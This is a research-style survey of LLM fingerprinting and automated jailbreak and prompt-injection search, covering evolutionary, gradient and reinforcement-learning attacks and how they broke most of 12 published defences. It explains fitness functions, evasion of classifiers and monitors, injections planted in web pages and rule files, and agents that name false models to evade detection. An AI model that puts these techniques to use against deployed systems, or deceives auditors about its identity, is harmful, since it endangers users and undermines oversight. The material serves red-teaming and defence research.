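Investigators with access to the weights can do better. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' internal patterns linked to refusal. Removing a model's safety training lowered its similarity to the original to about 0.5, but unrelated model families scored below 0.1. But a company suspected of copying a model may offer access only through an application rather than to the weights.

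### Targeted fingerprints, watermarks and stolen models

LLMmap, AdaptPrint and ZeroPrint are *untargeted*, meaning they compare how models respond to queries that don't depend on any one model's secrets. To make a *targeted* fingerprint, a model's owner searches for queries that only that model and its descendants answer in a chosen way. TRAP, for example, uses GCG, the token-swapping technique also used for jailbreaks, to find a string that makes the model return a chosen number. TRAP scored 0.712 on LeaFBench, almost level with ZeroPrint, but it needs white-box access to the original model, which an owner has but a customer checking a closed model doesn't.

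A *watermark* is a signal that someone deliberately embeds. *FLIPS* (2026) distinguishes this from fingerprinting, which it describes as an analysis of patterns that nobody embedded in advance. An owner can therefore fingerprint a model that is already public, but has to add a watermark before release.

Researchers don't use the words "fingerprint" and "watermark" consistently. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) uses a watermark as a fingerprint. It compares its method with an earlier scheme that trains a model to give 1,024 unusual replies, such as "Deutsch" when someone asks for Germany's official language. Nasery and colleagues call such schemes "invasive fingerprints" because planting the replies changes the model. Checking a model for those replies later serves the same purpose as any other provenance test.

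*Model extraction* means using access to a model to build a working imitation of it or recover some of its parameters, whereas fingerprinting only identifies the model. The two are connected because provenance tests try to detect copies, including distilled ones. Distillation can also make identification less reliable. Some models misidentified themselves, and Pasquini and colleagues attribute many of these errors to training on text from other companies' models, most often OpenAI's.

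### What makes fingerprinting fail

LLMmap's accuracy was 95.3% in its creators' tests, 74.4% in Bhardwaj and Mishra's, and between 36.6% and 57.4% in AdaptPrint's. The teams used different candidate models, system prompts and versions of LLMmap, so these figures don't measure the effect of any one change. But they show that accuracy on one set of simulated applications may not carry over to another.

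System prompts are probably a large part of the problem, since the AdaptPrint team used several long ones written for real services. Filters that reject off-topic messages are another obstacle. When Li and colleagues ran each method's queries through one, it rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 and 3 of AdaptPrint's 54.

Fingerprinting methods usually handle random variation in a model's answers by repeating each prompt and averaging the results. ZeroPrint scored 0.607 when it sent each prompt once and 0.720 with 20 repeats, and further repeats added little. AdaptPrint stayed effective across six randomness settings, though the team tested this on only two applications.

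Further training affects fingerprinting more when it changes a model's general style. Pasquini and colleagues compared five further-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. A version with its refusals removed was the closest to the original, because it still answered most other questions the same way. A medical version, which had started to say that OpenAI made it, was the furthest. AdaptPrint traced two other descendants of Llama 3.1 8B back to it in 8 of 12 tests.

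If the model being tested is missing from the candidate list, a fingerprinting method can name the wrong model with high confidence, as in the Bayesian example. LLMmap uses an additional classifier to spot such models from their distances to every signature in the database. The classifier was right 82.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. AdaptPrint names a model only if the best candidate's score beats the runner-up's by a set margin. A wider margin rejects more unknown models but also more correct identifications.

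All these methods also need the model to stay the same during the test. Bhardwaj and Mishra point out that a customer-support chatbot might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a better one, or have one model edit another's answer. An edited answer can carry traces of both models.

### Deliberate disguise

An application's developer can try to hide which model it uses. Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence that looks for answers containing a model's name or a typical refusal, and replaces them with answers from a randomly chosen model. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but accuracy returned to roughly its earlier level when they replaced the affected queries with other kinds. LLMmap also reached about 90% accuracy with thirty random everyday requests, such as asking for a film recommendation, once its classifier had trained on them. A developer can't block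 such requests without making the application useless.

A dishonest provider controls the model itself, so it has the stronger option of training it to imitate another model. Zhang and colleagues trained small models to imitate larger ones from the same family on the kinds of questions that auditors ask. LLMmap accepted the imitations as the larger model in 76% to 95% of tests, about as often as it accepted the larger model itself (81% to 92%). Imitations of a model from another family passed LLMmap at most 6% of the time, but they passed a different detector, based on general writing style, more than 95% of the time.

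The team's mathematical analysis suggests this works because a small adjustment can bring a weak model close to a strong one on a narrow range of questions, though it can't make them match everywhere. The imitations stayed weak at other tasks, so a customer who checks quality as well as identity might notice. One scored 8.7% on a test of school maths, compared with 49.6% for the model it was imitating. The experiments used older models with at most 14 billion parameters. They show that a provider could imitate a stronger model this way, but they don't measure how often providers do it.

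Someone running a stolen model can also interfere with the owner's tests. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten ownership schemes this way. Their attacks made every fingerprint query fail under eight of the schemes, and 94% and 65% of queries fail under the other two. Some attacks stopped the model from beginning an answer with its most likely words, which blocked memorised replies. Others filtered out queries made of random-looking tokens, which ordinary customers rarely send. The models remained useful for normal questions.

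*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports better resistance for LLMPrint, a targeted method. Attackers who knew the secret queries could train the fingerprint away completely, but nearly all the copied models remained detectable when attackers knew only the general method. Owners therefore have to keep the queries secret, which becomes harder once they use them in a public dispute.

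### Is fingerprinting an attack?

As in the hotel example, fingerprinting doesn't have to override an instruction or obtain a forbidden answer, but some methods borrow from jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three of LLMmap's eight queries contain text designed to make the model disregard its system prompt, which improved accuracy by 4% in one comparison. Under the definitions used here, those queries are attempts at direct injection, made to identify the model. Another query asks how to build a bomb, but it isn't a jailbreak, because its purpose is to get a refusal whose wording helps identify the model.

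Whether fingerprinting is legitimate depends on who does it and why. A customer checking a paid service is trying to detect fraud. A competitor may be uncovering something the travel company wanted to keep confidential. Extracting a system prompt can do the same, but it gets the model to reveal the secret, whereas fingerprinting infers it. LLMmap tested only applications that its researchers controlled, and says that others should get the application owner's explicit permission.

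Defenders can also fingerprint attackers. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy computer services that offer an intruding AI agent something valuable, such as login details. To get it, the agent has to state which model it runs on and write a plausible record of the change it is trying to make. Agents often gave false answers at first. One running on Claude Sonnet 5 named six older models before naming its own.

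The system therefore ignores names that agents commonly borrow and, if no believable name remains, compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. It picked the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the writing still provided useful evidence. Here the attacker is the one being fingerprinted, so not every use of the technique is an attack.

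### Does identification make a later attack more successful?

Security researchers often describe fingerprinting as the first stage of an attack, because an attacker who knows which model is answering can practise on it outside the application. The attacker can use a copy of an open-weight model, as in the earlier hotel example, or the provider's own service for a closed one.

The evidence that fingerprinting helps attackers is thin, though. The *LLMmap* paper demonstrates the full sequence once, on a simulated chat application that could search the web. LLMmap correctly identified the model as a version of Phi-3-mini. The researchers then optimised an injection on their own copy of the model and planted it in a web page, and the application promoted a fictitious cryptocurrency. They didn't try the same attack without identifying the model first, so the demonstration can't show how much that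 step helped. They cite earlier work comparing tailored and untailored injections, but it measures the value of knowing the model, not of an imperfect guess. Li and colleagues also cite other studies for the benefit to attackers instead of measuring it.

There appears to be no published experiment that runs the same attacks with and without a fingerprinting step. Such an experiment would have to count wrong identifications as well as right ones. If a is the accuracy of the fingerprint, r is the success rate of an attack tailored to the right model, and w is the success rate of one tailored to the wrong model, the attacker can expect

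success rate = (a × r) + ((1 − a) × w).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that r is 60%, w is 10%, and a general-purpose attack works 30% of the time. With LLMmap's original accuracy of 95.3%, fingerprinting would raise the success rate to about 58%. With the 36.6% that LLMmap scored in AdaptPrint's main test, it would lower the rate to about 28%, so the attacker would do better to skip it. The break-even accuracy is 40%, and it would be higher if general-purpose attacks worked better. Fingerprinting would be pointless if the application openly named its model.

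Identifying the model could still help an attacker avoid detection. Optimising an attack directly against the hotel assistant might take thousands of messages, any of which could alert the travel company. An attacker who works on a copy of the model needs to send the assistant only the fingerprinting questions and the finished attack.

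## Genetic and evolutionary search: how a program breeds prompts

An attacker with a private copy of a model can make thousands of failed attempts, but needs a way to choose what to try next. Evolutionary search bases each new batch of prompts on the best prompts from the previous one. The best-known kind is the genetic algorithm, which also combines pieces of two successful candidates, as a child inherits genes from both parents.

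### The algorithm

Most of the methods in this section are versions of one loop:

```
population ← starting prompts
score every prompt with the fitness function
repeat until a prompt is good enough or the budget runs out:
    keep the best prompts unchanged
    choose parents, favouring high scores
    crossover: combine parts of two parents into a child
    mutation: make small changes to some prompts
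    score the new prompts
    population ← kept prompts + new prompts
return the prompt with the highest score
```

Each pass through the loop is one generation. Keeping the best prompts unchanged, known as elitism, prevents the top score from falling between generations, provided the scores are stable. Crossover combines features from different candidates, and mutation adds features that none of them had. In this basic form, only the fitness function depends on what the prompts are for.

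### Two generations by hand

Suppose someone wants a prompt that makes a model answer in exactly three words. The program adds each candidate prompt to two questions, what bees make and why the sky is blue, and counts the words in the answers. Each answer earns 10 points, minus one for every word above or below three, with a minimum of zero. A candidate's fitness is its average score over the two questions. The answer lengths in this example are invented.

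| First generation | Words in each answer | Points | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Be brief. Write one sentence." | 7 and 9 | 6 and 4 | 5.0 |
| 2. "Answer the question. Use few words." | 5 and 6 | 8 and 7 | 7.5 |
| 3. "Be helpful. Explain your answer." | 20 and 30 | 0 and 0 | 0.0 |
| 4. "Answer the question. Give three facts." | 12 and 16 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |

The program keeps candidate 2 and chooses 1 and 2 as parents. Crossover swaps their second sentences, which produces candidates 5 and 6. Mutation then changes "few" to "three" in a copy of candidate 2, which produces candidate 7.

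| Second generation | Words in each answer | Points | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. "Answer the question. Use few words." | 5 and 6 | 8 and 7 | 7.5 |
| 5. "Be brief. Use few words." | 4 and 5 | 9 and 8 | 8.5 |
| 6. "Answer the question. Write one sentence." | 8 and 11 | 5 and 2 | 3.5 |
| 7. "Answer the question. Use three words." | 3 and 4 | 10 and 9 | 9.5 |

The best score has risen from 7.5 to 9.5. Next, the program could cross candidates 5 and 7 to produce "Be brief. Use three words." It would stop if that prompt scored 10.

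The search worked because the score gave partial credit. No answer in the first generation had exactly three words, so a yes-or-no score would have been zero for all four candidates, and the program would have had to pick parents at random. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which uses this kind of search to attack language models, likewise says that a binary score essentially turns the problem into random search.

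Searches that keep only the top scorers often lose useful material. In the example, candidate 4 already contained the word "three", but the program discarded that candidate because the prompt as a whole scored badly, and the word returned only through a lucky mutation.

### Three searches from 2023

The first well-known evolutionary jailbreaks date from 2023. They targeted models that are now old, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, but later methods still build on the designs of these attacks.

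Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, bred strings of tokens to add to the end of a harmful request. The first strings were random. Crossover joined segments of two strings, and mutation replaced one token with another. The attack had only black-box access, so the fitness function scored each string by the model's answers. It converted each answer and a target text into lists of numbers representing their meanings, then measured how similar the lists were.

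This gives partial credit, but an answer can resemble the target text without containing anything harmful. The search also took many queries. A run with 10 strings in the population, 100 generations and 50 requests per string used 50,000, and the largest run used 150,000. The resulting strings were gibberish, so a filter could spot them by their high *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model.

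AutoDAN, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, avoids gibberish by starting from a handwritten jailbreak and having a language model write variations on it. Its fitness function is the log-probability that the target begins its answer with a chosen agreeable opening:

fitness = log P(opening | prompt).

This score uses the same idea as prefix injection. It can show progress long before the attack works, because a prompt that raises the chance of the opening from one in a million to one in a thousand scores higher even though the model still almost always refuses. But the attacker needs the model's probabilities, which most commercial services don't fully reveal.

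AutoDAN searches at two levels. Within sentences, it gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then replaces words with higher-scoring near-synonyms. Within paragraphs, it swaps whole sentences between parents and has a language model reword the results. It picks parents with probability proportional to e raised to their fitness. Because fitness is a logarithm, a prompt that makes the opening twice as likely is twice as likely to become a parent. The two-level search kept improving after a version without the word-level search had stopped.

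GPTFuzzer, also called GPTFuzz (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), is based on fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. It starts with a pool of jailbreak templates written by people, each with a blank for the harmful question. The program picks a template, has a language model alter it, fills in the blank and sends the result to the target. A separate model judges whether the attack worked. If it did, the program adds the altered template to the pool, and otherwise discards it.

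A pass-or-fail judge sounds like the binary score that makes a search blind, but GPTFuzzer can also use a template's record. One of its rules for choosing the next template gives each a score of

r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is how often the program has chosen it, N is the number of rounds and c is a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked, and the second favours neglected ones. Yu and colleagues found that this rule could still become fixated on one early success, so they designed another based on tree search. They reported success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when they started from templates that had failed.

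### Gradients and learned choices

GCG, the token-swapping method described earlier, has almost the same objective as AutoDAN but doesn't use a population. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, start with one string and calculate a gradient, which estimates how much each possible token swap would raise the probability of an agreeable opening. They measure the actual effect of a sample of the most promising swaps, keep the best, and repeat. An evolutionary search has no such estimate, so it has to try a change to find out whether it helps. The gradient made GCG effective, with 99 of 100 harmful behaviours obtained from Vicuna, but it requires white-box access, and the strings are usually gibberish. The strings still transferred to some closed models, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1%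 on Claude.

Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *When LLM Meets DRL*, argue that genetic attacks waste queries because they choose their mutations at random. For the simple problem of finding a target in a grid, they calculate that random search needs at least three times as many visits as guided search. Their attack, RLbreaker, uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose one of five changes based on the current prompt: rephrase it, cross it with another, write a similar one, shorten it or expand it. They report that RLbreaker beat AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and GCG across six models.

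The grid calculation doesn't show how much a jailbreak search wastes, because a space of prompts lacks a grid's clear directions. GPTFuzzer's choices are also only partly random, since it uses past success to pick the template and chooses only the type of change at random. Training RLbreaker's network also uses queries.

A later study of prompt injection gives the argument more support. *Learning to Inject* (2026) compares AutoInject, an attack trained by reinforcement learning, with an evolutionary search that uses the same generator, critic and budget. On a set of banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, AutoInject succeeded 36.57% of the time and the evolutionary search 13.9%. On two small open models, the evolutionary search was competitive, at 40% and 35%. Learning which changes to make may therefore matter more against harder targets. However, the AutoInject team had to rebuild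 the evolutionary search from a description that left out some details, so the original might have done better.

### Keeping the best of every kind

A search for the single best prompt tends to fill its population with near-copies of one successful prompt. This is fine for an attacker who needs only one prompt, but a developer looking for weaknesses wants to find as many kinds of weakness as possible. *Quality-diversity search* looks for a collection of strong prompts that differ from one another.

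The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites. It sorts candidates into a grid, for example by topic and style, and keeps only the best one in each cell. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell. In the three-word example, a grid with a separate cell for prompts containing a number would have kept candidate 4, and with it the word "three".

Rainbow Teaming applies this to jailbreaks. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten risk categories, such as violence or fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. Each round works as follows:

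1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random, and a different cell to aim for. It favours cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style. The program drops the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target model answers the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current occupant produced, and the prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

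The team chose comparisons over scores because judge models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. The other reason is that a score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher.

GPT-4 judged that, after 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates count only the prompts kept in each cell after an average of 20 attempts per cell, so they are a poor guide to how often a single new prompt would succeed. But they show that the models had weaknesses in nearly every combination of topic and style.

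Rainbow Teaming did better than both a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that altered prompts only within their own cells. This suggests that a trick that works for one topic can be adapted into an attack for another. Training models to refuse the prompts it found also made the models more resistant to later rounds of the same search. According to Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), Meta used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3.

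### Four generations of Gemma

A developer can also run the same search on successive models to see whether they are getting safer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) did this for four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026.

The search breeds combinations of three components rather than wording. Each candidate has one of six strategies (such as role play or a hypothetical framing), one of six encodings (such as Base64, or none), and a harmful request from one of seven categories. The grid has a cell for every combination, which should make 252 cells, although the paper gives its size as 6 × 6 × 8, or 288.

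A small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, scores each answer:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A refusal | 0 |
| Neither harmful nor relevant | 0.1 |
| Relevant but harmless | 0.3 |
| Harmful but off the subject | 0.7 |
| Harmful and relevant | 1 |

The intermediate scores give the search something to climb. Only scores of 0.7 or more count as successes in the results, which are averages over three runs for each evolved grid:

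| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, no evolution | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Evolved attacks, all categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Evolved attacks, cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Evolved attacks, misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than the model it replaced, and Gemma 4 was the safest of the four overall. Every run on Gemma 3 had a higher rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but with three runs per model, these differences aren't statistically significant. The six results from two models can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those divisions are as extreme as the one observed, so chance alone would separate the two models this cleanly 10% of the time.

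Evolution roughly tripled or quadrupled the success rate for most of the models, but the comparison favours the search. Each plain request was tried once, while a run of 200 generations with 50 candidates each tests about 10,000 attacks, or around 40 per cell, and keeps the best. Some of the gain could come from making more attempts and selecting the easiest requests in each category.

When Mitra replayed the evolved attacks on other model generations, they produced harmful answers only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. An attacker who fingerprinted the hotel assistant and got its model generation wrong could therefore breed an attack that rarely works on it.

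The biggest limitation is the judge, because one small model guided the evolution and also scored the final attacks and the replays. The search can learn to exploit any error this model makes consistently. A larger model checked 46 answers that the small judge had labeled harmful and labeled 34 of them (74%) harmful too. The results depend just as much on how success is defined. The first version of the study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which gave rates of 34% to 69%. The revised version, from November 2026, also requires the answer to be harmful, and its rates are two to three times lower.

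Mitra's earlier study, *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), had a different scoring problem. It used a simple check for refusal phrases that gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer and more for compliance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet neither complied nor flatly refused, so every strategy's best score was 0.4, which left no basis for favoring one strategy over another. Attacks on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.8. Claude's flat scores may reflect its style of refusing as much as its safety, and the search was small, with 30 candidates over 30 generations.

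### Two goals at once

A fitness function can also have more than one part. EvoJail, from *Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), looks for attacks that succeed often and draw fluent answers, using low perplexity as the measure of fluency. These goals can conflict, so there may be no single best attack. The search instead looks for the *Pareto front*, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one goal without doing worse on the other.

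EvoJail breeds pairs of small programs, one that scrambles a request, for example by reordering its words, and another that unscrambles it. Changing a line of code at random would usually break the program, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the mutations and crossovers. EvoJail also gives the model a record of whether each parent did better or worse than its own parents. If the second program doesn't undo the first, the model gets up to ten attempts to repair them.

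EvoJail came first in 15 of 18 tests against six other methods, on a measure of how well each method covered the two goals together. CodeAttack, a method designed by hand, won the other three, all on GPT-4.1 nano. The measure suits EvoJail, which was built to pursue those two goals. DeepSeek-V3 designed EvoJail's attacks and also judged whether attacks had succeeded.

### Species instead of a grid

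A grid can contain only the kinds of attack that its designer thought of. ToxSearch-S instead groups similar prompts into species during the search and usually breeds within a species. Its fitness function is the toxicity score that an automatic moderation service gives the model's answer, reduced by 15% if the model refuses.

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, reported a peak toxicity of about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, over five runs of each. Their larger comparison, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), gave three methods 1,000 evaluations per run and found no significant difference in peak toxicity after seven runs each. The median peak was lowest for ToxSearch-S, the method with species.

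That comparison also gave different results depending on how diversity was measured. RainbowPlus, which uses a grid like Rainbow Teaming's, found toxic prompts that were further apart in meaning on average, while ToxSearch-S found more separate clusters of them.

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell compared two ways of measuring similarity between prompts and two ways of grouping them into species. They did ten runs of 2,000 evaluations for each combination. One similarity measure compared the prompts' meanings and mostly produced species that each covered a single topic. The other was based on whether two prompts logically implied each other. With one of the grouping methods, it produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics.

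The best prompts became less varied in meaning under all four combinations, and more species didn't reliably prevent this. So a developer can't treat a high number of species as evidence that a search has found many different weaknesses.

### Breeding prompt injections

Evolutionary search also works on prompt injections, but they are harder to score than jailbreaks. A jailbreak search can send a prompt and check the reply. To test an indirect injection, the program has to plant the text in a web page, file or tool result, give an agent an ordinary task, and see whether the agent does what the attacker wants.

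*Genesis* (2025) attacks agents that browse the web. It keeps a library of strategies that have worked, picks those relevant to the current task, and has a language model combine their strengths into new strategies. The model then uses these to write an injection for the page. As in Mitra's studies, the search evolves strategies, and the model writes the finished text afresh each time.

*The Attacker Moves Second* uses the same general design for jailbreaks and injections, in which a language model sees a sample of past candidates and proposes improved versions. The researchers tried a version of MAP-Elites and a much simpler algorithm, and concluded that the choice of algorithm probably has little effect on success. This fits a wider change since 2023. When the mutator is a capable model that can read why earlier attempts failed, it produces much of the improvement that used to come from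 selection and crossover.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests candidate injections by inserting them into the tool results of AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. The attacker then sees everything the agent did, and whether it completed the user's task, the attacker's task or both. A second model uses this information to score each attempt from 0 to 10, so the search can distinguish partial successes from complete failures. A real attacker who plants text on a hotel's web page would usually see much less.

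*AutoDojo* (2026) describes its method as evolutionary search "in effect". The population is a leaderboard of injections, and the fitness function is the attack success rate. A language model diagnoses why an injection failed, then revises it or combines it with others. If recent changes have stopped helping, the program forces a switch to a new strategy. The cycle of scoring, selecting and varying is the same as in Open Sesame, but without random changes like Open Sesame's token swaps.

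The most recent example, PackHallu, breeds text for the rule files that guide coding agents on a project. The text is meant to make an agent hallucinate software packages, meaning that it recommends ones that don't exist. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes a search in which a language model writes several variations of each current prompt. The program tests every variation on a random sample of coding tasks, using a stand-in for the target agent, and passes the best few to the next round. It doesn't use crossover, and even the best parents don't carry over to the next round. At the end, the program picks the highest scorer from all rounds, so a good early prompt isn't lost.

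### Same search, different fitness function

Crawford and McClure (2026) provide the clearest evidence that one search can produce different categories of attack. They reuse AutoDAN in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, which studies AI agents that examine a compiled program and report what it does. Building on earlier work with a colleague, they hide text in the program that makes the agent describe a different program.

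Both attacks look for the text a that maximises

log P(t | context containing a),

where t is a chosen response. In AutoDAN, t is an agreeable opening to an answer that the model should refuse, so the search produces a jailbreak. Crawford and McClure set t to the report that the agent would give on the other program. Nothing in that report needs to be forbidden, but it isn't the analysis that the user asked for, and the text reaches the agent through data. The search therefore produces an indirect prompt injection.

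In the three-word example, the search was a form of prompt engineering because its score came from a word counter. Automatic searches for useful prompts came before the attacks that copied them. With a different score, the same loop would produce jailbreaks or fingerprinting questions, as in the hotel example. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists other uses, including producing queries for copying a model and documents that degrade a system's search results.

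But changing the fitness function usually means changing more than one line of code. The score depends on where the program puts each candidate and what surrounds it, so a search for injections needs an application with instructions to override. A new goal may also need different starting prompts, and if a language model writes the mutations, it may need new instructions. None of these changes alters the algorithm.

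A single fitness function can also reward a jailbreak and an indirect injection at once. This would happen in a search for the hotel-page text described earlier, which made the assistant show customers forbidden content.

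## What automated search did to published defences

A search program can attack a defended model in the same way as an undefended one, because a blocked attempt just gets a low score. In October 2025, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere used this approach on 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Their paper is called *The Attacker Moves Second* because a defender has to commit to a design, which an attacker can then study and adapt to.

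Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero, usually against *fixed* attacks, which are texts written in advance and sent unchanged.

### The 12 defences

Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model, and four add a classifier to detect attacks. The other two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and flags the data if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different task, and flags the data if the agent makes any of the same tool calls.

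| Defence | Approach | Meant to stop | Automated attack used | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt: sets trusted text apart with markers | Injection | Evolutionary search | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt: repeats the user's request after the data | Injection | Evolutionary search | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt: adds optimised safety text | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning, gradient | 0% | 98% |
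| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Injection | Reinforcement learning | 62% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Injection | Evolutionary search | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | Injection | Evolutionary search | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Injection | Evolutionary search | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | Injection | Evolutionary search | 0% | 71% |
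| Model Armor | Classifier | Injection | Evolutionary search | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Injection | Reinforcement learning | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Secret | Injection | Evolutionary search | 0% | 89% |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these figures. Its summary chart gives Model Armor 0% under fixed attacks and RPO 99% under adaptive ones, but the table here uses the more detailed results. Unlike the other figures, Data Sentinel's 80% measures how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task.

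The team tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the table doesn't rank them.

### Which attack broke which defence

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. RPO was the only defence they tested with two automated attacks. Reinforcement learning had a 98% success rate against it, compared with 96% for GCG, the gradient method. The results therefore don't show which method is best overall, though the researchers describe gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommend the other methods.

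The search attack, the version of MAP-Elites mentioned earlier, is evolutionary in most respects. It keeps its population in several groups, called islands, and sorts texts into a grid by length and diversity. In each round, a language model writes eight new texts, and a second model scores them from 1 to 10. The search has no separate crossover step, but the first model can combine ideas from earlier attempts. The search could make up to 800 attempts at each of 80 test scenarios.

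The reinforcement-learning attack trains the attacking model. In each session, the model gets five tries at a target and sees the reply and a score after each one. The program runs 32 sessions for each case, then updates the model's weights to favour what worked. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such tricks.

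People did better still. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them scored 75%, and the other two scored lower than the program.

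### The same methods against both kinds of defence

Reinforcement learning broke two defences against jailbreaks and two against prompt injection. The main difference was how the search scored each attempt. For jailbreaks, the score combined the target's probability of producing a harmful text with a classifier's output on the answer. For StruQ, a prompt injection defence, it was based on the probability of a chosen phrase, which could be harmless. The search method therefore doesn't show whether an attack is a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

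The evidence for evolutionary search is narrower because the team used it only against injection defences. However, AutoDAN had already shown that evolutionary search can also produce jailbreaks.

Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap less than the attacks do. The researchers left out defences such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before reading any outside data, because these were guaranteed to block their attacks in most of the chosen scenarios. Planning first makes the agent somewhat less useful, since many tasks require it to change its plan after reading something. It also does little against jailbreaks.

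### Why a fixed list overstates a defence

Designers can train a defence on a published list of attacks, or adjust it until it blocks them. A good score then shows that the defence handles those attacks, but an attacker can write others. Willison calls fixed examples "an almost useless way to evaluate these defenses" (*New prompt injection papers*, 2025).

Fixed attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. AgentDojo's standard attack text, which the team used for most of the injection defences, worked on GPT-5 Mini 0% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have had a perfect score against it. The evolutionary search broke the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios. *AutoDojo* found a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5: the fixed attack succeeded against the undefended model only 0.3% of the time.

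The reverse can happen when the model is weaker. Seven of the injection defences in the table protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defence, the attack success rates on that model were 30% for the fixed attack and 100% for search. With Spotlighting they were 28% and 99%, barely an improvement. The search needed a median of 13 attempts to find a working text against the undefended model and 14 against Spotlighting.

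PIGuard slowed the search, which failed in 29% of scenarios and needed a median of 46 attempts in the rest. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its resistance may come from blocking too much, so a version with an acceptable number of false alarms could be easier to break.

Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on the open model Llama 3.3 70B without any information about the defence. When the attacking model was told how MELON worked, it found a way to make its instructions apply only during the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

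### A hundred tries at 2%

Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive results comes from the number of attempts. At the 2% success rate of the two public injection competitions described earlier, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

The attacker has a 50% chance of success after 35 attempts and a 99% chance after 228. Cutting the success rate per attempt from 2% to 0.2% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. This could discourage a person typing by hand, but it is a small obstacle for a program.

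In the human competition, MELON reduced the share of submissions that worked from 11.1% to 0.4% on one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode. Even at that lower rate, 500 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success, so the defence looks much weaker when judged by whether any attempt succeeds.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the estimate can be wrong in either direction. A 2% average could come from attempts that work 10% of the time on a fifth of the targets and never on the rest, in which case 100 attempts would break only about 20% of the targets. Near-copies of one text also tend to fail together. The evolutionary search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 attempts, which wouldn't happen if each new attempt had the same chance as the last.

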